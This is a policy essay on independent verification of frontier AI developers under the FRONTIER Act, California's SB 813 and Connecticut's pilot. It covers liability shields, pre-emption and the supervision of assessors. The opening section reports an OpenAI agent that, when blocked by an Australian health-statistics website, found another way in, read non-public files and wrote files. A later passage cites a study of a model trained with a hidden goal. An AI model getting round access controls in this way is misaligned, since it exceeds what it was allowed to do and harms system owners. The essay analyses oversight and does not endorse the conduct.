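On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing the agent internally with questions about Australia. When the website blocked its access to some files, the agent found another way in. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports that it read non-public files and wrote files to the system. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but there is no evidence that it obtained personal data.

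OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing earlier tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September but did not mention the breach. The company told the government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox for security reports. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the way OpenAI notified the government was unacceptable, and the government set up a task force whose work includes considering whether anyone committed a crime.

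If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, OpenAI might not have had to report this. Nobody stole model weights, and nothing close to a catastrophe happened. The agent got round the Australian website's controls, but there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. The remaining ground for a report is loss of control, which is supported by OpenAI's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend". But OpenAI had sent the agent online to find information, so the agent did not have to escape from anywhere, and OpenAI could presumably have stopped it at any time. The Hugging Face attack fits the definition much better.

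If "loss of control" is read broadly, OpenAI would have had to tell the Under Secretary by 14 August, assuming it knew enough on the day it discovered the breach. The 24-hour rule would not have applied because nobody's life was in danger. The breach was almost certainly not reportable under SB 53, since it injured nobody and the deception category does not fit. Even if it had been, OpenAI would have had until 26 August to inform California.

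An IVO might have had a clearer duty to act. OpenAI took 54 days to notice that its agent had broken into a government system. Although reading health statistics is not a catastrophic risk, an IVO that had judged the company's monitoring adequate could reasonably have changed its mind because of the delay, and it would then have had seven days to report to the Under Secretary. The IVO would first have had to learn of the breach from OpenAI or find it in the company's records.

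No reporting deadline could have shortened those 54 days, because every deadline starts when the developer learns of the incident. Better monitoring or a duty to search the records of each test promptly might have shortened them. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, warns that oversight under the bill "begins too late" without records made at the time. OpenAI apparently had such records but did not examine them closely enough until August.

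The bill's most obvious failing in this case is that it would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia anything. The bill sends a developer's report to the Under Secretary and any state attorneys general who have opted in, but it does not require anyone to warn the victim. Congress should make developers notify the owner of any computer system that their models enter without permission. With a 72-hour limit, Australia would have known by 14 August, more than two weeks before Altman met Marles.

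## Why developers would submit: liability protection, mandates and reputation

An assessor can find weak monitoring or an unreported breach only if the developer gives it access. Legislators can encourage developers to do this by protecting verified developers from lawsuits, or they can require developers to hire an assessor. They can also rely on customers to prefer companies that outsiders have checked. California's SB 813 initially offered legal protection but ended up relying almost entirely on customers. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to hire an assessor.

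### How SB 813's shield shrank

The March 2025 version offered an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. A defendant only had to show that the model or application was certified by an MRO at the time of the injury. The defence covered all claims for personal injury and property damage except those for intentional misconduct. Because it did not mention developers, a company that only used the product could also rely on it.

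After the Judiciary Committee's hearing in April, Senator McNerney replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption. Under the version of 1 May, as the California Senate Committee on Appropriations describes it, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had used reasonable care, unless someone introduced admissible evidence that the court found contrary. The presumption would have benefited only developers, and only slightly. A person suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness, so rebutting the presumption would mostly have required evidence the plaintiff needed anyway. It would not have helped against product defect claims, which can succeed in California without proof of carelessness. The committee's staff thought the presumption might encourage some people to sue and make cases more complex, at a cost of about $10,500 per court day.

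The enacted law, which GovBuddy reproduces, offers even less liability protection. An audit's adherence to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case. A judge would probably have admitted such evidence without this provision. The law also states that it does not make anyone liable solely for failing to comply with a standard, so a developer is no worse off in court for ignoring the scheme.

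### One death under five rules

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff applied the original shield to an example. A developer gets certification for an AI application that drives cars and sells it to a company with a fleet. The company notices serious safety problems but sends the cars out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The table shows how the pedestrian's family would fare under that shield and under four alternatives.

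| Rule | Claim against the fleet company | Claim against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Fails unless the misconduct was intentional | Fails unless the misconduct was intentional |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Ordinary law applies | Court presumes care until the family produces contrary evidence, such as tests that revealed the fault |
| SB 813, enacted | Ordinary law applies, and a qualifying audit is relevant evidence | Ordinary law applies, and a qualifying audit is relevant evidence |
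| Connecticut | Ordinary law applies, and the court may hear about a verification that covers this risk | The same, unless the developer was reckless, misled its verifier or ignored a required correction |
| Ball's proposal | Ordinary law applies | Ordinary law applies, because Ball leaves out self-driving cars |

The March 2025 version produces the worst result because it protects the company that knew about the danger and could have kept the cars off the road. A company can know about a fault without intending a death, and the committee's staff called intent "an extremely high bar". They added that companies would benefit from not examining certified products, since a company that never did so could not be shown to have caused harm on purpose. Limiting the protection to developers, as the May version did, would have helped this family at least as much as weakening the protection.

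### Narrower protections

Connecticut's rule dates from the General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the first version of the state's pilot. It lets a court hear about a verification only when a private party sues over an injury or property damage and the harm is within the scope the state approved. If the state approved an IVO to check whether chatbots encourage self-harm, a developer could not use that verification to defend against a claim that its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. The developer also could not use the verification against the Attorney General or a state agency.

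A developer loses the benefit of this rule if it acts wilfully or recklessly, misleads the IVO about something material, or fails to make a correction that the IVO required. The corrections condition is a good idea because it gives the IVO some influence over problems that are serious but not yet emergencies. The drafting is careless, though, because the exception cancels the whole rule, when legislators presumably meant to remove only the developer's benefit. The rule also bans using a verification against the state, so a reckless developer could argue that it is no longer bound by that ban.

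Ball's safe harbour would protect a certified developer from liability only when other people misuse its models. A pensioner defrauded by a criminal using a certified model could not sue the developer, but she could if the model had escaped from the developer's own test environment and defrauded her. Claims under consumer protection or civil rights statutes would also survive. The March 2025 version of SB 813 offered much broader protection. The Judiciary Committee's staff thought it would block a family's claim against the developer of a certified companion chatbot that had encouraged a suicide, even though another bill then pending would let such families sue.

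Ball also suggests weaker versions. Full protection might stop at some level of harm, such as $500 million of property damage or a set number of deaths. Above that level, the developer would have only a presumption of reasonable care or no protection at all. This would keep the threat of lawsuits for the worst accidents, though somebody would have to estimate the damage before any trial. Alternatively, a presumption of reasonable care could replace the safe harbour and apply to every kind of tort claim. Ball expects some developers would then decline to join.

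### Are the courts too unpredictable?

One argument for shielding developers from liability is that court outcomes are hard to predict. Most injury cases settle or are dismissed, Ball points out, so few set a precedent that other companies can follow, and juries have awarded very different sums for similar harms. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability made insurance unaffordable, and sometimes unavailable, for makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment. In *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, the Reason Foundation also valued the predictability that the bill offered developers, but warned against letting voluntary bodies acquire coercive power.

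This uncertainty is mainly a reason to publish clear standards and limit awards. Ball himself credits later reforms with making the system more predictable. Many states, for instance, capped some kinds of damages and gave companies a defence if their products complied with federal standards. That defence resembles SB 813's shield, except that a public regulator set the standards, rather than a private body that the company had chosen and paid.

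Ball also fears that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by far more than a month in its competition with China. This seems exaggerated, because a jury's verdict in one case does not bind other courts and the developer can appeal.

Ball supports his comparison of AI to the telephone network with a thought experiment. Humans are still apes until somebody discovers a spring whose water gives them full intelligence, and the question is whether the person who sells the water should be liable for everything anyone ever does with that intelligence. The seller surely shouldn't be, but nobody is proposing liability that broad for AI. Under negligence law, the seller would be liable only if they had failed to take a reasonable precaution.

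The case for liability protection is stronger for open-weight models. Their developers cannot monitor how people use them or stop people from removing the safeguards, so a plaintiff could always argue that a closed model would have been safer. A court that accepted this argument would in effect treat every open release as negligent. A legislature could address this by telling courts to consider the benefits of openness, without also shielding every other developer.

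### What a shield would cost the public

The Consumer Attorneys of California raised the best objection to the shield. Courts can already treat compliance with a good safety standard as evidence of reasonable care, so clients of an MRO with good standards would rarely need a special defence, while the defence would protect careless companies if the standards were poor. Without the shield, a careful company would still have to pay to fight a lawsuit it eventually wins, but a procedure for dismissing weak cases early would reduce that cost without blocking strong ones.

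The Judiciary Committee's staff were more worried about incentives, expecting certified developers to do the minimum that their certificates required and stop looking for new dangers. Suppose a certified developer finds a fault that it could repair for $5 million, preventing injuries that would cause $20 million in losses on average. If injured people could recover half of their losses in court, the developer would expect to pay $10 million and would make the repair. Under the March 2025 shield it would expect to pay nothing, so only its reputation, its managers' consciences or the risk of decertification would give it a reason to act. If a presumption of care only reduced the expected payment to $7 million, the repair would still save it money.

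Lawsuits deter catastrophes less than they deter ordinary accidents. A company worth $100 billion has no more to lose from a $1 trillion disaster than from a $100 billion one, since either would bankrupt it. A liability shield would therefore weaken developers' incentive to prevent ordinary accidents, such as the pedestrian's death, more than their incentive to reduce the mass-casualty risks that IVOs are mainly meant to assess.

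Nobody has given a good answer to the complaint that victims could go uncompensated. Under the original bill, the pedestrian's family would have received nothing from the fleet company or the developer. The defrauded pensioner could still sue the criminal, who might be impossible to find or have no money. Ball praises the American vaccine compensation scheme because more of its money reaches injured people, but that scheme pays them instead of making them sue, while his proposal would block some lawsuits without creating a fund. A fund paid for by certified developers would make the proposal much fairer, though it would make certification less attractive to them.

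### What the protection is worth to a developer

Weaker liability protection makes developers less likely to join. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer expects injury claims to cost it $20 million a year, and that verification, with the changes an assessor would demand, costs $6 million. Joining would save it money only if the protection cut the cost of claims by more than $6 million.

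| Legal effect of verification | Share of claim costs avoided | Saving | Net effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete shield | 100% | $20 million | Gain of $14 million |
| Weak presumption of care | 20% | $4 million | Loss of $2 million |
| Relevant evidence only | 5% | $1 million | Loss of $5 million |

Only the complete shield would persuade this developer to join for legal reasons alone. But if about half the money paid out in tort cases reaches victims, as Ball estimates, that shield would cost injured people around $10 million a year. A developer that expected only $1 million in claims would stay out even if offered a complete shield.

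Three advocacy groups that opposed SB 813, including the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, preferred to avoid this bargain. They wanted legislators to regulate AI developers like makers of other products that can do substantial harm.

### Compulsion by size

The FRONTIER Act takes this approach. The bill's text in the U.S. House of Representatives gives developers no protection from lawsuits, although it protects the IVOs. Its requirements depend on a developer's size.

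| Type of developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model and on critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had revenues above $50 million in the past 36 months | Also register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit |
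| Very large frontier developer | Has also spent at least $10 billion and had revenues above $5 billion in the past 36 months | Also retain a licensed IVO |

A developer would have to check its revenue and spending totals, including those of its affiliates, on the first day of every month. Money spent on security and safety testing would count towards the spending threshold. Once the law was fully in force, a developer that grew into a higher tier would have 90 days to meet that tier's requirements.

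Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, defended the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This is sensible, because small companies are less able to afford auditors and lawyers. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up that had spent $12 billion of its investors' money and earned $40 million would be in neither of the upper tiers. It could train one of the world's most dangerous models without publishing a framework, undergoing an audit or retaining an IVO. Officials could only raise the thresholds, so they could not fix this by regulation. Congress should drop the revenue test for companies with very high spending.

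A very large developer that refused to retain an IVO could owe up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That would be more than a fifth of annual revenue for a company that only just met the revenue threshold, with average revenue of $1.7 billion a year. It would be 0.7% for a company with revenue of $50 billion, and some managers might regard that as an acceptable expense. An injunction is a more serious threat to a rich company, because defying a court order can lead to further penalties for contempt.

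The federal Attorney General could sue for either remedy, and so could state attorneys general who had opted in to receive reports. But a federal lawsuit would bar a state from suing over the same violation and would suspend any case the state had already started. A federal Attorney General friendly to a company could therefore take over a state's case and pursue it half-heartedly.

### Pre-emption

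In return for these duties, developers would get a single set of national rules. The bill would override state requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside assessment or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. States could still apply laws that do not single out AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence law. They could also regulate the use of AI, protect minors and set conditions for their own purchases. California's IVO law and Connecticut's pilot would probably survive because neither requires a developer to do anything.

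The word "new" is ambiguous. The sponsors intend the bill to override the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier developers, but a state could argue that duties already in force are not new.

A worse problem is that the clause shields every company that builds or owns an AI model, including those too small for the federal duties. Suppose a frontier developer has revenues of $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI in three years. Illinois will require it to have a yearly audit from 2028. The FRONTIER Act would cancel that requirement and would not impose a federal one, because the company has spent less than $1 billion.

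Timing could also create a gap, because the pre-emption clause has no delayed start, while developers would have at least a year to arrange their first federal audit. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, reports that AVERI, the non-profit that promotes independent audits, wants state laws to remain until the federal replacements are ready. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that a court might also strike down the bill's transparency duties but leave the ban on state laws standing. One sentence making pre-emption depend on the federal duties would prevent this.

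Trahan's November outline would avoid most of these problems by leaving stricter state laws in force, but it would also remove one of the industry's main reasons to support the bill.

### Where companies and legislators stand

OpenAI supports mandatory outside assessment but has not endorsed the whole FRONTIER Act. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers this in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The article notes that the company had never before backed a federal mandate of this kind. Anthropic also supports mandatory assessment.

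Some conservatives distrust this enthusiasm. Amuse on X warns that established companies can afford rules that would badly hurt their rivals, and reports that Vice President JD Vance was uneasy about frontier companies asking for regulation. The suspicion is reasonable in general, but the IVO requirement exempts smaller rivals. The largest companies may simply want national rules to replace the growing number of state ones. A developer that already spends heavily on safety also gains when the law makes its closest competitors do the same.

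Trahan's office collected reactions to the bill, including praise from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and from Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who liked its focus on a handful of companies. A sponsor's office naturally picks favorable quotations, but Bullock and several others also asked for changes. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the bill's predecessor within hours of the draft's release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

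In November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill that would require the government to review powerful models before their release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to each covered model. The agency would have 30 days to look for abilities useful in cyberattacks or in making biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and could take 30 more. Release would generally depend on the developer following the NSA's recommendations. Gottheimer said that month that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

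Republicans have backed government testing before. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would have made developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, by contrast, asks for voluntary access and rules out compulsory licensing.

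Gottheimer is right that the NSA knows more than any private assessor about how attackers operate, and a review before release is much better than one that may come months later. But his bill would let a developer release a model if the government missed its review deadline, so an overworked agency could let a dangerous model through by default. A review tied to release would also do little about models used only inside a company. Congress could combine the two approaches by having the NSA test models for weapons risks while IVOs examine how companies manage their models from day to day.

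### Who would volunteer in California?

California's enacted law doesn't require developers to hire an IVO and gives them little reward for doing so. Developers that hired one would have to recover most of the cost from customers. The Judiciary Committee's staff suggested in 2025 that the trust of businesses, consumers and government buyers might be incentive enough. Ball similarly expects developers to need good reputations to sell automation to banks and other regulated companies, and he thinks an official certificate could influence developers more than a fine would.

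The final law weakens this incentive because it offers no certificate or state endorsement. A developer can advertise only that a designated IVO examined its system, and customers would have to find out for themselves what the IVO checked and found.

Developers with good safeguards and cautious customers, such as hospitals, are the most likely to volunteer. Some companies may also join because it takes little extra work. Under the law, the state agency must accept audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable, so a developer that has to be audited in Illinois might reuse much of that work.

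Once the safest developers had hired IVOs, customers might suspect the others of hiding something, which would push the next safest to hire one too, and so on. But this works only if customers care about the risk and can tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one. A bank, for example, cares a great deal whether an AI agent leaks its clients' data but has much less reason to pay extra for a model that terrorists would find harder to misuse.

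Hiring an IVO can also be risky for a developer with something to hide. If the IVO found a fault and the developer failed to repair it, an injured person's lawyers might obtain the report and use it to prove that the developer knew about the fault. California's law does not prevent this, and it probably shouldn't, but the risk gives careless companies another reason not to hire an IVO. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, a group that wants to slow AI development, told CBS News that developers probably would not take strong enough measures unless government stepped in.

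Connecticut's evaluation of its pilot may measure how much of the industry took part. It should also compare participants with the companies that stayed out, because the pilot could attract many careful companies without reaching the careless ones. In the meantime, either state could create demand for IVO assessments by requiring one for any high-risk AI system it buys. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to do this, and a company that did not want the assessment could still sell to other customers.

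## Government supervision of the private bodies

Governments turn to private assessors partly because they have few AI experts of their own, and the same shortage makes it hard for them to tell whether an assessor is any good. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), written for the June draft of the federal legislation, describes IVOs as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". If so, the regulator may struggle to keep up with both the IVOs and the developers.

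Checking an assessment takes less skill than carrying one out. An official who could not design a test for help with biological weapons can still ask how many specialists ran the test, how long they spent, and whether their records support the report's conclusion. The government can also test assessors on problems whose answers officials already know. American regulators do this with medical laboratories, which must analyse samples whose contents the examiners know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers and their colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. A public laboratory could prepare a few such models each year and give them to every IVO to examine. No American law or bill on IVOs requires this, but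 the FRONTIER Act would probably let the Under Secretary add it to the licensing rules.

### What officials can see

| | SB 813, March 2025 | SB 813, enacted | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | Yearly, covering certifications and the adequacy of evaluation resources | Yearly, covering methods and changes in governance or funding | An assessment of each client at least every six months |
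| Records | Body keeps documents for 10 years | No general retention period, but poor documentation counts against an IVO | IVO keeps reports and supporting materials for five years |
| Repeat assessments | None | None | Under Secretary may order one at any time |
| Review of the whole market | None | None | Yearly, by the Government Accountability Office |

California's agency will see much less than the Under Secretary would. Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, an IVO's yearly report need not include findings about any company, and the first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation. The law also gives the agency no express right to read an IVO's working papers. The agency should make access a condition of designation, which it presumably has the power to do.

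The Under Secretary would have a lot of material to review but might have no staff to read it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that the post exists only because of one line in the bill's definitions. The office would have no money and no special power to hire technical staff. The June draft gave the work to CAISI. It would have raised CAISI's budget from $15 million to as much as $100 million a year and let it pay experts more than the normal federal scale. Trahan may restore some of this, but as of 26 November her revised bill existed only as a summary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

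Employees of an IVO would often be the first to know that a manager had softened a report to please a client. The bill's confidential channel is for critical safety incidents, so it does not clearly cover such misconduct. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Extending the channel to misconduct by IVOs would cost almost nothing.

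### Grounds for revocation

| | SB 813, March 2025 | SB 813, enacted | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the government act? | No, it may revoke | No, the agency writes procedures for suspension and termination | Yes, once it makes the relevant finding |
| Dishonesty | Materially misleading plan | Material misrepresentation in an application, report or disclosure | Materially misleading plan |
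| Poor work | Systematic failure to follow the plan | Failure to follow appropriate standards, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, or conduct that casts doubt on competence | Failure to follow the plan that materially impairs the IVO's work, or any breach of its duties |
| Loss of independence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obsolete methods | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Bad results | A certified model causes "significant harm" | Not listed | Verified models fall short of the bill's safety standard, unless the IVO gave warning |

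Both industry and advocacy groups objected to the wording of the first version of SB 813. The California Chamber of Commerce asked what "significant harm" meant. Three advocacy groups told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that words such as "materially" and "significant" would stop the Attorney General from acting against a body that had misled the state in small ways or whose certified models kept causing lesser harms. The Chamber had the better point about harm from certified models, because a certified driving system ten times safer than human drivers would still kill somebody eventually, and one death is surely a significant harm.

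The FRONTIER Act would leave officials less discretion. The U.S. House text would require the Under Secretary to revoke the licence of an IVO that "failed to comply with its obligations", with no exception for minor breaches. Read literally, this provision would end an IVO's business over one supplemental report filed a day late. With only two or three IVOs in the market, officials would probably avoid finding any of them in breach.

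The bill needs milder penalties for independent verification organizations (IVOs). It forbids them to knowingly make material misrepresentations, but its fines apply only to developers. Prosecutors could charge an IVO's staff under the general law against lying to the federal government, though they would have to prove intent. A fine or a six-month ban on new clients would be more useful against ordinary carelessness, because officials could impose either one and developers would still have a verifier.

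Judging IVOs by results appears to have been a late addition. The summary in *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists only failures of independence, obsolete methods and non-compliance as grounds for revocation. The July bill added bad results as a ground, along with the exception for an IVO that gave warning and was ignored, which would also have to prove that no fault in its own work caused the failure.

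The exception encourages IVOs to report bad news, but it could also lead them to write too much. An IVO that lists 80 possible weaknesses has protected itself against accusations about any of them, but officials may miss the two that matter. The Under Secretary could require IVOs to rank their findings by seriousness, and could give credit only for prominent warnings. The exception also doesn't protect an IVO that worked carefully but missed a weakness nobody could have found. It should, because otherwise IVOs will be penalized partly for bad luck.

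### Judging assessors by rare disasters

Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, welcomed the bill and called for "independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Holding verifiers accountable for outcomes is sensible for common harms, such as payment fraud, but catastrophes are too rare for it to work.

Suppose an IVO has verified five models for four years each, a total of 20 model-years, and none has caused a catastrophe. If each model had a yearly chance *p* of causing one, the chance of this record would be (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%. The record therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above about 14% per model. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below 1% would take about 300 model-years without a catastrophe. Five developers with four models each would need 15 years to accumulate them, and by then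 the models and the IVO's methods would have changed many times.

Telling a good IVO from a bad one is almost as hard. The table compares a careful IVO with a careless one. Each model built by the careful IVO's clients has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, compared with 1% for the careless IVO's clients.

| Model-years verified | Chance of a clean record, careful IVO | Chance of a clean record, careless IVO |
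|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 300 | 74% | 5% |

Even after 100 model-years, the careless IVO has a better than one in three chance of having had no disasters, and the careful one has a 10% chance of having had at least one. Supervision by outcomes can give officials a reason to investigate after a disaster, and IVOs may be more careful beforehand because they could lose their licences. But officials cannot use outcomes to establish that an IVO is good, or to identify a bad one in time to prevent a disaster.

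Near-misses are more informative than catastrophes because they are more common. Suppose that for every catastrophe there are 100 near-misses, such as an escape that the developer stops in time. Over ten model-years, the careful IVO's clients would have one near-miss on average and the careless IVO's would have ten. If officials investigated any IVO whose clients had four or more, they would wrongly suspect the careful one about 2% of the time and overlook the careless one about 1% of the time.

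Real near-misses would be harder to interpret. A developer with good monitoring finds more of them, so a simple count could punish the IVO with the most honest clients. Counting only incidents that resulted from a weakness the IVO should have found would be fairer. Small accidents may also have different causes from large ones. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had been reassured by its low rate of personal injuries, which was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. The Under Secretary would have the incident reports needed to compare IVOs, but would publish only anonymised totals, so outsiders could not make the same comparisons.

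Re-checks can reveal a careless IVO before anything goes wrong. If a second team examined several of an IVO's clients and found 40 serious weaknesses, a careful IVO that overlooks one in 20 would have missed about two, while a careless one that overlooks a quarter would have missed about ten. One round could therefore reveal more about an IVO than decades without a catastrophe. But the second team might share the IVO's blind spots, so officials should sometimes use one with different methods.

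### Inspections of financial auditors

The United States already has a large system for checking private assessors. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. The board is a non-profit corporation controlled by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Levies on listed companies and brokers provide most of its income, and its budget for 2025 was about $400 million.

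The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, mostly risky ones with a few picked at random. Without repeating the whole audit, they read the working papers and question the staff to see whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion. The board publishes the faults it finds in individual audits, without naming the clients, but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. It can also fine firms and suspend or expel them.

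In 2023 the inspectors found that 46% of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. In 2024 the figure fell to 39% overall, and from 26% to 20% for the four largest firms. The accounts in these audits were not necessarily wrong, and the figures probably exaggerate how common poor audits are, since inspectors tend to pick audits where they expect problems. Still, the figures are high for a mature profession with detailed standards and two decades of inspections. New IVOs with no settled standards are likely to do worse.

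Two studies suggest that inspections improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, separating those the PCAOB could inspect from those in countries that barred its inspectors. The auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), by Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after inspections began, presumably because investors trusted the figures more. Both studies rely on indirect measures, because nobody can observe audit quality directly.

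Inspections work less well when firms know what the inspectors will examine. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and the firm revised some of its working papers. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. If a new AI office recruited from IVOs, and its staff hoped to work for one later, they would face the same temptation to leak inspection plans.

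The PCAOB's method would suit IVOs. An inspector could take a favourable finding, such as a conclusion that a model's safeguards against weapons requests are strong, and ask for the evidence behind it. The FRONTIER Act already requires IVOs to keep that evidence and show it to the Under Secretary on request, but doesn't require anyone to examine it. With only a handful of IVOs, a few dozen skilled inspectors could inspect every IVO each year at a small fraction of the PCAOB's budget. Congress should fund these inspections and make them compulsory.

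### Immunity for licensed assessors

The FRONTIER Act protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits. If a model causes a catastrophe, nobody can sue the IVO that assessed it for the resulting losses, provided the IVO had a licence when it made the assessment. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". The bill takes its definition of that term from a law protecting vaccine makers in health emergencies.

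The exception is narrow. The injured person must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that followed the bill's requirements and the Under Secretary's guidance cannot be guilty of misconduct. The plaintiff cannot demand the IVO's documents until the court has ruled on the IVO's motion to dismiss or the IVO has passed up its chance to file one. Since the public would see only a redacted report, most families would lack the evidence to get that far. The exception does not cover property damage. If an IVO deliberately hid a weakness and the resulting cyberattack destroyed $2 billion of property without hurting anyone, the owners could not recover anything from the IVO.

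The best argument for immunity is that few organisations would do the work without it. The bill counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion, which is over 150 times the yearly budget of AVERI, the non-profit that promotes independent audits. An insurer could hardly price such a risk without any claims history, and the IVO doesn't control the model. Immunity would also take fairly little from victims, because an IVO could pay only a tiny part of their losses and they could still sue the developer.

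The main argument against immunity is that it removes a reason to take care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff made this argument about AI companies, but it applies to assessors too. An IVO with immunity would have only its licence and reputation to lose. Investors can sue American accounting firms for taking part in fraud, and sometimes for careless work on a share offering, yet the largest firms still find the business worthwhile.

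The bill's immunity could even encourage leniency. It covers losses from a catastrophe but not a developer's claim that a harsh and mistaken report made it lose a major customer. An IVO would therefore be almost safe from lawsuits if it was too lenient, but a rich client might sue it for being too strict. The IVO could try to exclude such claims in its contract, but the client might refuse.

A cap on liability would be better than near-complete immunity. An IVO that earned $5 million a year might have to carry $50 million of insurance and be liable up to that amount for gross negligence, with no cap for deliberate deception. The law should protect honest reports from developers' lawsuits. Victims of a major disaster would still get little from the IVO, but its insurer would have a reason to examine its methods, and that would give the government some expert help with supervision. If insurers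 refused to sell such policies, Congress could provide the coverage for the first few years.

### The constitutional limit on private power

American courts restrict how much public power Congress can give to private organisations under the private nondelegation doctrine. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers help set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a federal commission made the decisions. According to *The Fifth Circuit's Holding in National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2025), the resulting test allows a private body to use government power only if it "functions subordinately" to an agency with "authority and surveillance" over it.

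The main current legal dispute over government supervision of private bodies concerns horse racing. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 put a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of rules on doping and track safety, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states, found the original law unconstitutional because the FTC could not review the authority's policy choices. Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FTC change the authority's rules. The FTC also approves the authority's yearly budget after inviting public comment.

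Three appeals courts have since accepted the revised rule-making system but disagreed about enforcement. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that the authority could not constitutionally investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, levy fines and seek injunctions "without the FTC's say-so". TDN's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Reverses District Court Decision on HISA* reports that the FTC can review sanctions afterwards, but the judges did not consider that enough. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and Ohio among other states, upheld the law in 2023 and again in December 2025. In 2023 it reasoned that the FTC could use its power over the rules to control enforcement, for instance by requiring the authority to get approval before bringing a case. The Eighth Circuit also upheld the law in 2024, but it must reconsider.

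All three courts had to reconsider the law because of a Supreme Court decision about telephone subsidies. TDN's *Anti-HISA Lawsuit by Three States Asks for Yet Another Go* (2026) reports that in June 2025 the justices voted 6–3 to reject a claim that the Federal Communications Commission had given a private company too much authority over the subsidy programme. The company calculated how much money the programme needed, but the commission had the final say.

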